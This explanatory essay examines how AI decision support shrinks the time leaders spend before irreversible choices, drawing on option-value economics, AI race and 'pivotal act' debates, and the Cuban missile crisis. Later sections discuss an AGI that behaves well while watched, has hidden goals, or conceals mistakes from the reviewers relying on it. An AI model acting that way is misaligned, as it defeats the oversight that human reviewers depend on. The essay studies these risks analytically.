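# AI decision support and the time leaders take before irreversible choices

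## What slow deliberation consists of and which parts AI shortens

Armed forces, governments and companies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in decision support systems, software that analyses information and suggests options to the person who decides. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Current systems learn from data, and those with language models also draft briefings. Work that took a staff days can now take hours or minutes.

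Faster staff work clearly helps with most decisions. The dispute is about irreversible choices, meaning decisions whose main effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or harm. Examples include a military strike, a merger, and the release of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which its developer cannot call back once others have copies. Leaders facing such choices had time to think partly because their staffs needed time to work. It is much less clear how speeding up that work affects the leaders' thinking.

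### The stages of a decision

Suppose a government learns one morning that a hostile neighbour has moved missiles into a warehouse near the border, and the president has to choose whether to bomb it. Intelligence officers gather satellite images, intercepted calls and a report from someone who saw the trucks. Analysts work out what the material means. They may agree that the missiles are there but disagree about whether the neighbour is planning an attack or fears one. Planners then draft courses of action, which are detailed options for the president to choose from. One plan is to send aircraft that night, another is to wait until the missiles leave town, and a third is to pass a warning through a friendly embassy and keep watching. Each includes a list of forces, an estimate of civilian deaths and a guess at the neighbour's response.

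Lawyers check the options against two bodies of law. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force, with explicit exceptions such as self-defence, so they ask whether the country may strike at all. International humanitarian law governs conduct once force begins, so they also ask whether dropping this bomb on this building at this hour would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Then the advisers argue. The defence minister expects the missiles to be gone by Wednesday; the foreign minister thinks the neighbour's ruler is frightened and would accept a way out. The president listens, perhaps sends a question back to subordinates, and decides. Authorisation comes last, when the order goes to an aircrew who can turn back until they release the weapon.

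Decision latency is the time between recognising that someone must choose and acting on the choice, which here runs from Monday's report to the bomb's release. It includes staff work, in which people gather and analyse information, draft options and carry out legal review before the leader decides. It also includes judgement time, in which the people responsible weigh the choice, hear objections and may change their minds. The two overlap in practice. A minister who reads the first report on Monday has begun to judge long before planners have drafted anything, and one awkward question can make the analysts re-examine their images.

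Military writers often use a simpler scheme, the "OODA loop" of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act. Wood and colleagues fit decision support into this loop. Software sorts raw intelligence during the observe and orient steps, then generates and ranks courses of action for the decide step. But the loop has no separate step for legal review or for the quarrel between the two ministers, which take up much of the time spent on judgement.

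### What gets faster

AI first saves time in gathering information. The data company Palantir says its MetaConstellation product combines feeds from satellites, radars and social media, identifies vehicles and changes in terrain, and answers questions in plain English. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already relies on machine learning for much of its first pass over satellite images, because there are too many for people to look at. The United States has used such tools, including the Maven Smart System, in its war against Iran. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the aim was to get information to commanders sooner.

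AI has also changed drafting. In an account published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, staff describe planning an operation with an AI tool. The tool read the incoming documents, extracted the relevant factors and produced a structured draft, so the operations officer brought a working product to the briefing instead of a folder of marked-up notes. People still had to validate the essential tasks and judge the assumptions and risks. The staff rate a more modest use most highly, software that turns a commander's spoken thoughts into the formal prose of a military order.

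AI for generating options is at an earlier stage of development. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a system under development for the US Army that would let commanders simulate courses of action in the middle of an operation, which current command platforms cannot do. Early experiments showed both benefits and practical constraints. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a system explicitly intended to cut the time between detecting an event and presenting options to a human. It has no prototype yet. In legal review, a language model can find the rules and draft the memorandum, but a person still has to judge whether the expected number of deaths is too high.

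Long considers how far up the chain of command this might go, using the example of the "Black Book", the paper binder that a US president would consult before ordering a nuclear strike. Moving the same pages to a tablet might change little. Adding links to other databases would let the president follow a thought without asking anyone. Next, the software could infer what the president is looking for but does not know how to request. Finally, it could recommend courses of action with their pros and cons, as human advisers do, but faster. Long thinks each step is potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the one before. He also warns that generating options rapidly can cause trouble for the people deciding if the rest of the system does not keep up.

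### What does not

AI does not shorten other parts of the week. The neighbour answers the embassy's warning when it chooses to. The defence minister may come to share the foreign minister's view, but only overnight and for reasons that have little to do with how fast the briefing arrived. Nobody can know on Monday whether the missiles will move on Wednesday.

Software can forecast all of these, and a forecast that arrives in seconds may tempt a leader to treat it as the actual reply. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, gives reasons not to: success means such different things in different conflicts that past cases may be a poor guide, and morale, will and luck are hard to measure. These reasons concern the limits of data in war, which better models might not overcome.

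While the staff was busy until Wednesday anyway, waiting for the neighbour's answer added no delay. Once the options are ready by Monday noon, waiting becomes a separate decision that someone in the room has to defend.

### The protection that nobody designed

Staff work slowed leaders down as a by-product, and the delay had some unplanned benefits. Many people handled the strike plan during the two days it took to produce, including the imagery analyst, the weapons planner, the lawyer and perhaps a liaison officer who knew that a school had reopened across the road. Any of them might catch a mistake. People also had time to form objections, since they often cannot put a doubt into words until the next morning. The situation could change in that time too, and by Tuesday night the missiles might have left or the neighbour's ruler might have telephoned.

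Long asks whether a president's decision would change if information came faster and without a human staff officer bringing it, but he leaves the question open. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) collects policy briefs from a research project on AI and decisions to go to war. In one brief, Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that new software re-routes the flow of information, which disrupts chains of command and the reviews that go with them. They particularly fear that institutions will allot less time to checking the software's output, until checks seem redundant or become impossible.

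In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect people to remain the final arbiters of whether to use force, but think this is less reassuring than it seems. A leader may keep the formal power to decide while doing little more than endorsing conclusions that nobody in the room can audit. Their concern rests on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Overreliance is narrower and means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini make a similar case about decision support wherever time is short, including in nuclear early warning.

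Renic adds action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing, as when goalkeepers dive at penalties though they would do better to stand still. He cites press testimony about Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets. Officers reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The case applies only in part to a cabinet weighing a single strike, because these officers were approving one target after another. But it suggests that an approval step can remain in place after nearly all the time for judgement has gone.

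The old delay was still an unreliable safeguard, because it depended on who happened to be in the building, and an officer who saw the plan might well have kept quiet. Renic himself calls the human record dismal, because leaders have overrated their chances of victory for as long as they have fought wars, and American officials in Vietnam relied on statistics that were often irrelevant or wrong. Having plenty of staff did not prevent those officials' mistakes. AI also need not reduce the number of views that reach a leader. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, which may each run their own systems and send up competing assessments. They see this mainly as a source of confusion, but it might also restore some of the disagreement that faster staff work removes.

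### Whether the delay is worth keeping

On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held a roundtable in Washington for more than 60 people from government, industry and research. One unnamed panellist said that delay in responding to a possible nuclear escalation can itself help to de-escalate it. On this view, diplomatic messages and other human channels let governments move more slowly and with more constraint than accelerated decision-making would. Participants also warned that faster systems can make institutions brittle if they leave less time for judgement, communication and correction. The organisers' list of policy options includes avoiding designs that automatically shorten deliberation in a crisis. Participants did not agree on whether AI will make nuclear weapons more or less dangerous.

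Renic reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of war. He wants decisions on force to keep some "slack", or room to weigh political, legal and moral considerations, and he compares over-optimised decision-making to the just-in-time supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. At a lower level of command, Stewart and Hinds (2023), who advise the International Committee of the Red Cross, question in *Algorithms of war* whether a faster tempo benefits civilians caught in a conflict. An article in Wavell Room, a British military journal, discusses "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down to reduce civilian casualties by giving soldiers more time to see and understand what is in front of them.

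Others regard the delay as wasteful and dangerous. If the missiles in the warehouse are launched on Tuesday, people will die because the paperwork took two days. James Mingus, a retired general and former vice chief of staff of the US Army, writes that staying in the "data layer", the routine handling of information, "saps momentum and invites defeat". He wants AI to automate basic tasks, with human judgement as the backstop. Osonde Osoba, in a brief for Erskine's report, describes a hypothetical in which slow procedures for the responsible use of AI weaken deterrence by lengthening the time a state needs to respond. A rival who knows that an answer will take days may gamble on finishing first. Osoba supports such procedures in general, which makes the objection harder to dismiss.

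The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January that called for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, telling commanders that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Hegseth was writing about how quickly the armed forces learn and adopt AI. They could adopt it quickly and still leave the president time to deliberate. The strategy therefore conflicts less directly with the Federation of American Scientists panellist's remark than the Federation suggests.

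A more hopeful view is that AI gives leaders more time to think. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that commanders and staffs will spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, also writing for Erskine's report, suggest that AI could improve leaders' thinking in a nuclear crisis by helping them notice that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own moves may have caused it. They support this with thought experiments on past crises, including the Cuban missile crisis, but warn that overreliance on AI would depersonalise diplomacy.

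Much of the disagreement is about who gets the hours that the software saves. Suppose staff work on the warehouse strike falls from two days to two hours. If the deadline remains Wednesday, the president gains most of two days for argument and for the neighbour's reply, as Pfaff would expect. If the neighbour has similar software, or the generals now see no reason to wait, the deadline moves to Monday afternoon and the gain disappears. Whether that would be a loss depends on what harm waiting would do and what it might reveal. Spare hours also help only if someone uses them to object. Denzel (2026) argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that headquarters are now shorter of people willing to say no than of time.

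## Theory: when waiting before an irreversible choice is worth its cost

Since the 1970s, economists have weighed the losses from delaying an irreversible choice against the value of what people might learn by waiting. They first studied decisions about developing wild land, then decisions about building factories. The same reasoning applies with little change to a military strike or a merger.

### The value of keeping a choice open

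Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea that waiting before an irreversible choice can be worthwhile for decisions about nature. A government can build on a tract of wild land now, or leave it alone and decide again later. Once it builds, it cannot restore the land. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the land wild or built on, but everyone will by the later date. Cost-benefit analysis usually replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and picks the option with the larger total. This undervalues leaving the land alone, because it ignores the government's chance to use what it learns before deciding whether to build.

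Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the algebra. Write B₁ for the benefit in the first period, B₂ for the benefit in the second, θ for the unknown fact, and E for an average over everything θ might turn out to be. Building at once is worth

V(build) = B₁(build) + E[B₂(build, θ)].

Leaving the land alone is worth

V(wait) = B₁(wild) + E[max{B₂(wild, θ), B₂(build, θ)}],

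because the government will pick the better use once it knows θ. A planner who forgets about learning would calculate instead

V*(wait) = B₁(wild) + max{E[B₂(wild, θ)], E[B₂(build, θ)]}.

Choosing the best option after the information arrives gives an average payoff at least as high as choosing the option with the highest average payoff beforehand. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. V(wait) is therefore at least as large as V*(wait), and the difference is the value of the information to someone who can still act on it.

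None of this requires the government to dislike risk. Henry (1974) made the same point in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forest. He proved that planners who work with averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The result holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to bomb a building. For choices of degree, such as how much forest to clear, later economists found that it holds only under narrower conditions.

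Robert Pindyck and Avinash Dixit applied the argument to business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building today is worth a net $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386 in today's money. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86. Business schools teach that a firm should invest whenever the net value of building today is positive, a rule that ignores the value of waiting. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the year's lost income would outweigh the protection against a fall in price.

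According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the value of waiting matters when a choice involves uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Leaders in a crisis usually face the first two, but they can easily be wrong about whether they will learn anything by waiting.

### A threat that is probably real

Suppose advisers tell a president that a threat is real with probability 0.9. Striking gains 100 if the threat is real and loses 400 if it isn't, because the bombs would kill people who posed no danger and might start a war. Doing nothing has a value of 0. The expected value of striking now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, so on expected value alone the president should strike.

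Now suppose that the president could find out whether the threat is real by waiting a week, but that the delay would cut the gain from 100 to 90. In nine cases out of ten, the threat is real and the president strikes a week late, gaining 90. In the tenth, the president calls off the strike and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.9 × 90 = 81. The delay reduces the expected gain by 9 but avoids an expected loss of 40, so waiting leaves the president 31 better off on average.

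Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the delay takes away more than about 44 of the 100, since 0.9 × 56 is roughly 50. If a real threat had an even chance of materialising within the week, and striking after that gained nothing, the expected loss from the delay would be 50 and the president should strike at once.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that one should commit only when the loss from waiting exceeds the expected value of the information it would bring. In the strike example, the president should act immediately only if the odds that the threat is real exceed the loss from a mistaken strike divided by the loss from delay. That is 400 divided by 10, or 40 to 1, which means being about 97.6% sure. A president who had to choose today or never would need to be only 80% sure. Most arguments about whether to hurry in a crisis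 occur when people have good reason to be between 80% and 97.6% sure.

The president could gain by waiting a week even if the week didn't settle the matter completely. If it had only a one-in-four chance of exposing a false alarm, and never made a real threat look false, waiting would be worth 51, compared with 50 for deciding immediately. If the week revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only 41.

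Fisher argues that the measure he and Arrow devised is formally the same as the one Dixit and Pindyck use, but the two differ in this example. Arrow and Fisher's measure, the value of the information, is 40. Dixit and Pindyck's, the value of the right to postpone, is 31, because a president who postpones also bears the losses from delay. The two are equal only when waiting would seem best even to someone who expected to learn nothing. The smaller figure is the relevant one for leaders under pressure to act.

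### What a delay can teach

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. Some facts about a threat arrive this way, such as a reply from the other government, but others are already in satellite images and intercepted calls that nobody has had time to examine.

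AI changes this calculation when the uncertainty is about facts that are already in the files. If software can establish those facts on Monday afternoon, the president can strike that day if the threat is real and refrain if it is not, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. That is more than the 81 from waiting a week, so there is no longer a reason to wait. If the uncertainty is about what the other side will do next, the software does not change the value of waiting. A sensible president would want to know which kind of uncertainty advisers mean when they say they are "90% sure", because the number alone does not show it.

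Leaders can also learn by taking a small step. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI and compares running a pilot with committing at once and with waiting. A pilot costs something, but it teaches the company about its own circumstances while leaving the larger choice open. A government that sends a reconnaissance flight or a private warning does something similar, as does a developer that lets outsiders use an AI model through the developer's servers before releasing the weights. The small step must itself be reversible. If a neighbouring country shoots down the reconnaissance flight, for example, the flight may start the war that the government was trying to avoid.

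The same work cautions, based on earlier research, that postponing a decision creates an option only if the decider has a credible right to act later, faces limited losses in the meantime, and still has a real decision to make. If a cabinet has already privately decided to bomb, a waiting period serves none of its purposes, however long it lasts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) sets a related standard for people who receive AI advice. To deliberate meaningfully, they must be able to compare the courses of action critically, know the system's limits, and have enough time to reflect instead of simply accepting the advice.

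### Flaws that only time brings out

The strike example assumes the president lacks only one yes-or-no fact. Plans also contain mistakes that nobody is looking for, such as an old address for a building or a clause that would void a merger. A simple model shows how software and time both contribute to finding them. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose that each hidden flaw in a plan comes to light at a rate of 0.2 a day. The share still hidden after t days is then e^(−0.2t), or about 7% after 13 days. Now suppose the staff get software that finds 70% of the flaws twenty times faster, at a rate of 4 a day. The other 30% still surface at 0.2 a day, because finding them depends on things the software can't speed up, such as a colleague returning from leave, a letter arriving from abroad or someone having doubts after a night's sleep. The share still hidden becomes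 0.7e^(−4t) + 0.3e^(−0.2t).

| Days of review | Flaws surviving without AI | Flaws surviving with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 26% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 7 | 25% | 7% |
| 13 | 7% | 2% |

In a review of any given length, staff catch far more flaws with AI than without it, but cutting the review too short can outweigh that gain. An organisation that goes from thirteen days without AI to one day with it lets 26% of flaws through instead of 7%. A seven-day review with AI matches the old standard. If thirteen days was the right length before, seven is the right length now, because an eighth day would catch as many flaws as a fourteenth day used to. The model therefore supports cutting the review by about six days, but no more.

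Faster software would hardly change this. Even an instant tool would leave 25% of flaws after one day, because finding the rest depends only on time. The share of flaws the software can find matters much more. The staff would reach the old standard in a little over a day and a half if the software could find 90% of flaws, but would need nine and a half days if it could find 50%. An organisation deciding how much review to drop therefore has to know what its tools miss, which is harder to measure than their speed.

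The model favors AI by assuming that the software adds no mistakes of its own and that people keep looking for flaws as hard as before. If staff who trust the tool found the slow flaws at half the old rate, getting down to 7% would take fourteen days, a day longer than without AI.

### Who gets the saved hours

The hours AI saves on staff work become time for judgement if the deadline stays the same. Suppose a government in a crisis must decide within 72 hours, and staff work takes 60 of them. Assuming for simplicity that staff work and judgement do not overlap, 12 hours remain for judgement. If AI cuts the staff work to 6 hours and the deadline does not move, 66 hours remain. The cabinet then has time to send the paper back, hear from people outside the room and consider the decision over two nights.

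Leaders may instead discuss the paper as soon as it is ready and act after the usual 12 hours of discussion. Judgement time is unchanged, and the whole decision takes 18 hours. The leaders could truthfully say they debated the matter for as long as ever, but they have given up 54 hours in which the adversary might have responded and ministers would already have been thinking about the question.

In the flaw model, a quicker decision with AI is still better than a slower one without it, since 29% of flaws survive 18 hours with AI and 55% survive 72 hours without it. Using AI and keeping the full 72 hours would leave 16%. In a short crisis, the software finds more flaws than would have been found in the lost hours. Longer processes, such as reviews of a merger or a campaign plan, can end up worse, because the software makes up for only six days of lost review and an organisation can give up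 far more than that. This comparison covers only mistakes in the paper and leaves out the chance that the other side backs down, which may be the main benefit of waiting in a crisis.

A deadline set by outsiders is the best way to keep time saved on preparation available for deliberation. Shareholders vote on a merger on the date in the notice, even if the lawyers finish early. A law that sets a minimum period has the same effect. Leaders who expect an inquiry into any mistake also have a personal reason to take longer.

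Several pressures push leaders to decide quickly, and some would exist even without a rival. People notice the harm a delay causes and can blame whoever asked for it, but they can't see a disaster that the delay prevented. The leaders also have other decisions to make. A finished paper with a recommended option makes further discussion look like indecision, and if staff work that used to take 60 hours takes 6, managers may stop paying for the staff who did it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a reinforcing loop, taken from earlier research, in which AI speeds up decisions and "speed reproduces itself".

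### Rivals who also speed up

Competition reduces the value of waiting. Pindyck recognized from the start that a firm cannot wait if a competitor is about to enter a market that has room for only one. Grenadier (2002) modelled investors who each choose when to build based on what they expect the others to do, and found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait. Competition can also make companies wait too long when latecomers can copy a pioneer and avoid its errors, because each hopes another will go first. A side that waits for its opponent to strike first gains few advantages of that kind.

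Suppose the neighbour's staff now work as fast as the president's. A week's wait might lose the president 60 instead of 10, because the neighbour could use it to hide its forces or attack. Waiting would be worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, but striking at once is worth 50. The neighbour's ruler, looking at the president's software, may reason in the same way. Yet each would rather wait if it could count on the other to wait, because waiting would then be worth 81. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. It is easier to solve than the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting whatever the other does. Here a credible promise to go slowly would be enough, and each side would want to keep it. Software makes the promise harder to check, because a government that could decide in an hour looks the same from outside as one that needs a week.

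Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race between the United States and China for the most capable AI to reduce the time for decisions in a crisis. The two sides may also disagree about who is stronger, since nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that specialists disagree about whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, for example, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. In the terms of the example, leaders who believe they would lose 60 by delaying will hurry just as much if that figure is wrong.

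### A short lead in AI

A company or government could face the same choice on a larger scale if it had an AI capability decisive enough to permanently change the balance of power with its rivals, and expected them to catch up. Using the capability against them would be irreversible, but letting the lead lapse might be too.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, defines a "pivotal act" as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The term comes from the study of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers narrowed it, and by late 2021 they used it for events that decisively settle a win or make one much more likely. The entry keeps the definition strict so that nobody can apply it to work that is merely helpful, such as curing cancer.

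Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the best-known argument for needing such an act. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, would kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. He expects that two years after the first group gains the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it. If the leading group builds only a weak and safe system, someone else will build a dangerous one months later. He concludes that the leader must use its AGI to do something powerful enough to stop the others. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI. He does not advocate this, but uses it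 to show roughly how powerful the act would have to be, and he thinks nothing much weaker would work.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argues that the first company to build AGI should not attack the others, even though he accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it. He argues that such a company would probably develop other startling capabilities long before AGI, and could show them to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

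Critch also thinks the intention does harm years before anyone can carry it out. Rivals learn of it, partly from employees who change jobs, and fear for their property and their lives, so they race harder and take more risks. Colleagues begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves, and others will find it hard to stop the team from acting rashly. Critch wants humanity to have tools for shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

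In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposes reaching the same result through many institutions acting separately. He imagines much better computer security worldwide and devices that could disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Different companies and states would design, build and install the devices piece by piece. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounds gentler only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. That is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't address Critch's claim that a company which plans alone frightens the others into hurrying. Another critic, in *Pivotal acts means something specific*, dislikes the term "pivotal act" because it encourages people to look for heroic deeds, which is mostly not how people make complex systems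 safer.

### Whether slow institutions would miss the window

Yudkowsky's case implies that a holder who waits for governments will wait too long. A rough test using his own figures assumes that each of the five followers is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the two years, and that the first to arrive destroys the world at once. The chance of disaster is then about 5% within the first week, 19% within the first month and 97% within the first year.

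The risk that the act itself goes wrong is a reason to wait. If a botched pivotal act would be as bad as a rival's catastrophe, a month's pause is worthwhile when the act has more than a 19% chance of going wrong and the month would reveal whether it will. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. An AGI holder facing anything near that risk should wait a month, even on Yudkowsky's pessimistic assumptions about rivals, but not a year. Under these assumptions, a few weeks of internal review is justified, but years of treaty negotiation are not.

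Yudkowsky would probably dispute the condition that the month must reveal something. In *AGI Ruin* he expects many of the worst failures to appear only once a system is already dangerous, including cases where the system deliberately behaves well while its makers are watching. If he is right, the holder could learn the decisive fact only by acting, so Hanemann's assumption fails and the pause brings risk but no knowledge. Much of the disagreement about hurrying is about how far tests on weaker systems predict what a stronger one will do.

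Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. If the lead is shorter, a leader loses more with each day of delay. But if rivals can also catch up by stealing or copying after the leader acts, there is less to gain from acting, and a leader who hurries risks a war for an advantage that will not last.

Faster staff work would help governments with only part of this. Officials could assess a company's evidence, draft emergency powers and complete the legal review in days, but they would still have to persuade legislators and foreign governments. One reader of Critch's first essay wrote that people who favour pivotal acts already doubt that anyone can persuade the United Nations to care, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan.

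Another reader was more encouraging, writing that shocks do not make officials cleverer but do change their priorities. The reader argued that someone who had prepared vaccine factories, supply chains and emergency trial designs before COVID-19 would have found rapid approval much easier to get. With AI doing staff work, such preparation takes little effort. A ministry could keep detailed plans for twenty kinds of AI emergency, debate them slowly in calm conditions, and have only the remaining questions to settle when an emergency arrived.

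Governments could also try to postpone the deadline. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Yudkowsky grants that joint restraint by the powerful actors would postpone the deadline, though he thinks it would not remove it. Delay is valuable for the same reason as leaving the land wild, provided that researchers use the years to learn how to make such systems safe.

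Some pivotal acts would create time to think. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they can work on alignment without hurrying. One calendar week would give them almost two centuries of working time. This would relieve the pressure that makes other pivotal acts look necessary, although whoever controlled the AI would still have to trust it to carry out the act.

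### Whether slowness stops a rash act

The opposing claim is that institutional slowness protects everyone from a holder who acts alone and wrongly. This danger grows with the number of groups able to act. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when several groups can each take a step that affects all of them, and each follows its own judgement, the step is taken more often than is best. This happens even if every group wants only the common good, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If five groups each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 41%. If hurried review raised each group's chance of error to 20%, it would be 67%.

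Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which groups would hold back from acting alone. The case for this principle is weaker in practice than in the model. An opposing essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. People who broke with a cautious majority have sometimes been right, and an institution that prevents anyone from acting alone would also stop these people.

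A slow institution also restrains only those who have to go through it. A president needs planners, lawyers and officers before a strike can happen. A company with a decisive AI capability might need a few dozen engineers and no outside permission. It is slowed mostly by the difficulty of getting its own people to agree. Critch points out that people willing to take an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world are hard to hire, that newcomers disagree, and that those who leave may talk. He presents these as reasons why the plan would go badly, but they also slow the company down, and fast AI staff work would reduce that effect. A director who can get the legal opinion, the operational plan and the assessment of rivals from software needs to recruit fewer people, so there are fewer who might refuse or warn someone.

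The software might also be the system in question. Critch warns against letting an AGI even recommend such an intervention, since it could be deceptive or have undetected goals. In the flaw model, AI quickly finds 70% of mistakes, but that figure could be close to zero for mistakes that the AI shares or has reason to hide. A quick review could then look thorough and still miss them. If all five groups relied on the same AI, their errors would tend to coincide. Mistaken moves would be rarer, but when one group made one, the others would be less likely to object.

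The important comparison is between how fast a company can act and how fast anyone able to stop it can respond. If only the company has AI to do its staff work, it can choose an action and begin while a regulator is still arranging a briefing. If the regulator and the company's own board have equally good tools, they can examine the plan in the same hours and may object in time. If outsiders cannot keep up, the company has to impose the delay itself, for example by setting a waiting period in advance, before it has anything to gain by acting, as some AI developers now do with new models.

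## Historical cases: decisions made with days, hours or minutes to think

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-documented case in which leaders facing an irreversible choice had several days to think and changed course. President John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. Welch and Blight point out in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody else in the room knew about the taping, except possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general. Historians can therefore check what the advisers later remembered against what they said at the time.

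### October 1962: from an air strike to a blockade

An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba on Sunday 14 October. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the president on Tuesday morning, and the senior advisers met three hours later. In the transcript published by the JFK Library, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said the United States could either strike quickly or spend a few days alerting its allies and warning the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

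Most of the discussion was about the strike. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted any attack to come before the missiles were ready to fire. He also wanted it to hit the airfields, though he thought this might cause two or three thousand Cuban casualties. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, argued that a sudden, limited strike was safer because it might let Moscow back off, whereas a public build-up would force it to promise retaliation. A blockade came up only as an addition to an attack. Near the end Kennedy said, "We're certainly going to do number one", meaning a strike on the missiles. He had not decided how much else to bomb, and Bundy had to ask whether he had ruled out a political approach.

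On the evening of 16 October 1962, McNamara described a course between diplomacy and attack, in which the United States would watch Cuba openly and stop more offensive weapons from arriving. He added that it had major defects, and Kennedy went back to ranking air strikes (*Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow). The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17* list five bombing options from that meeting and record that the White House had talked only about carrying out the smallest.

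Opinion shifted toward a blockade over the next two days. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) recalls that by Wednesday McNamara was its strongest advocate, because it applied limited pressure that the president could increase later. Late on Thursday the president dictated a private record, now in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*, noting that opinions "had obviously switched" from a first strike to a blockade.

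On Friday the agreement broke down. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, pressed for a surprise attack, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force compared a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Naftali and Zelikow (2001) report in *The Presidential Recordings* that Bundy decided during a sleepless night that an air strike was necessary after all. The advisers then split into groups to work out each plan in detail. Government lawyers told them that a blockade needed no declaration of war and that the Organization of American States could authorise it. This mattered to the president, who had said on Thursday that he was anxious not to announce a state of war. On Saturday afternoon he chose the blockade and ordered preparations for bombing the missile sites by Monday or Tuesday.

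### What the days taught them

The advisers learned most about the strike. On Wednesday the Joint Chiefs' staff estimated that the smallest version would take 52 sorties, or flights by single aircraft. By Sunday the plan for attacking the missile sites and suppressing their defences took about 350, partly because analysts had found more launchers. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* records that General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said on Sunday that the best he could offer was to destroy 90% of the known missiles. Officials thought the known missiles were at most 60% of those on the island, so even a very successful strike would have left nearly half the missiles. The president heard these figures a day after he had made his choice, but McNamara had already warned on Saturday that a strike would miss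 at least a third of the missiles.

The advisers also had time to argue about whether it was right for a large country to launch a surprise attack on a small one. Robert Kennedy writes that they spent more time on this question during the first five days than on any other.

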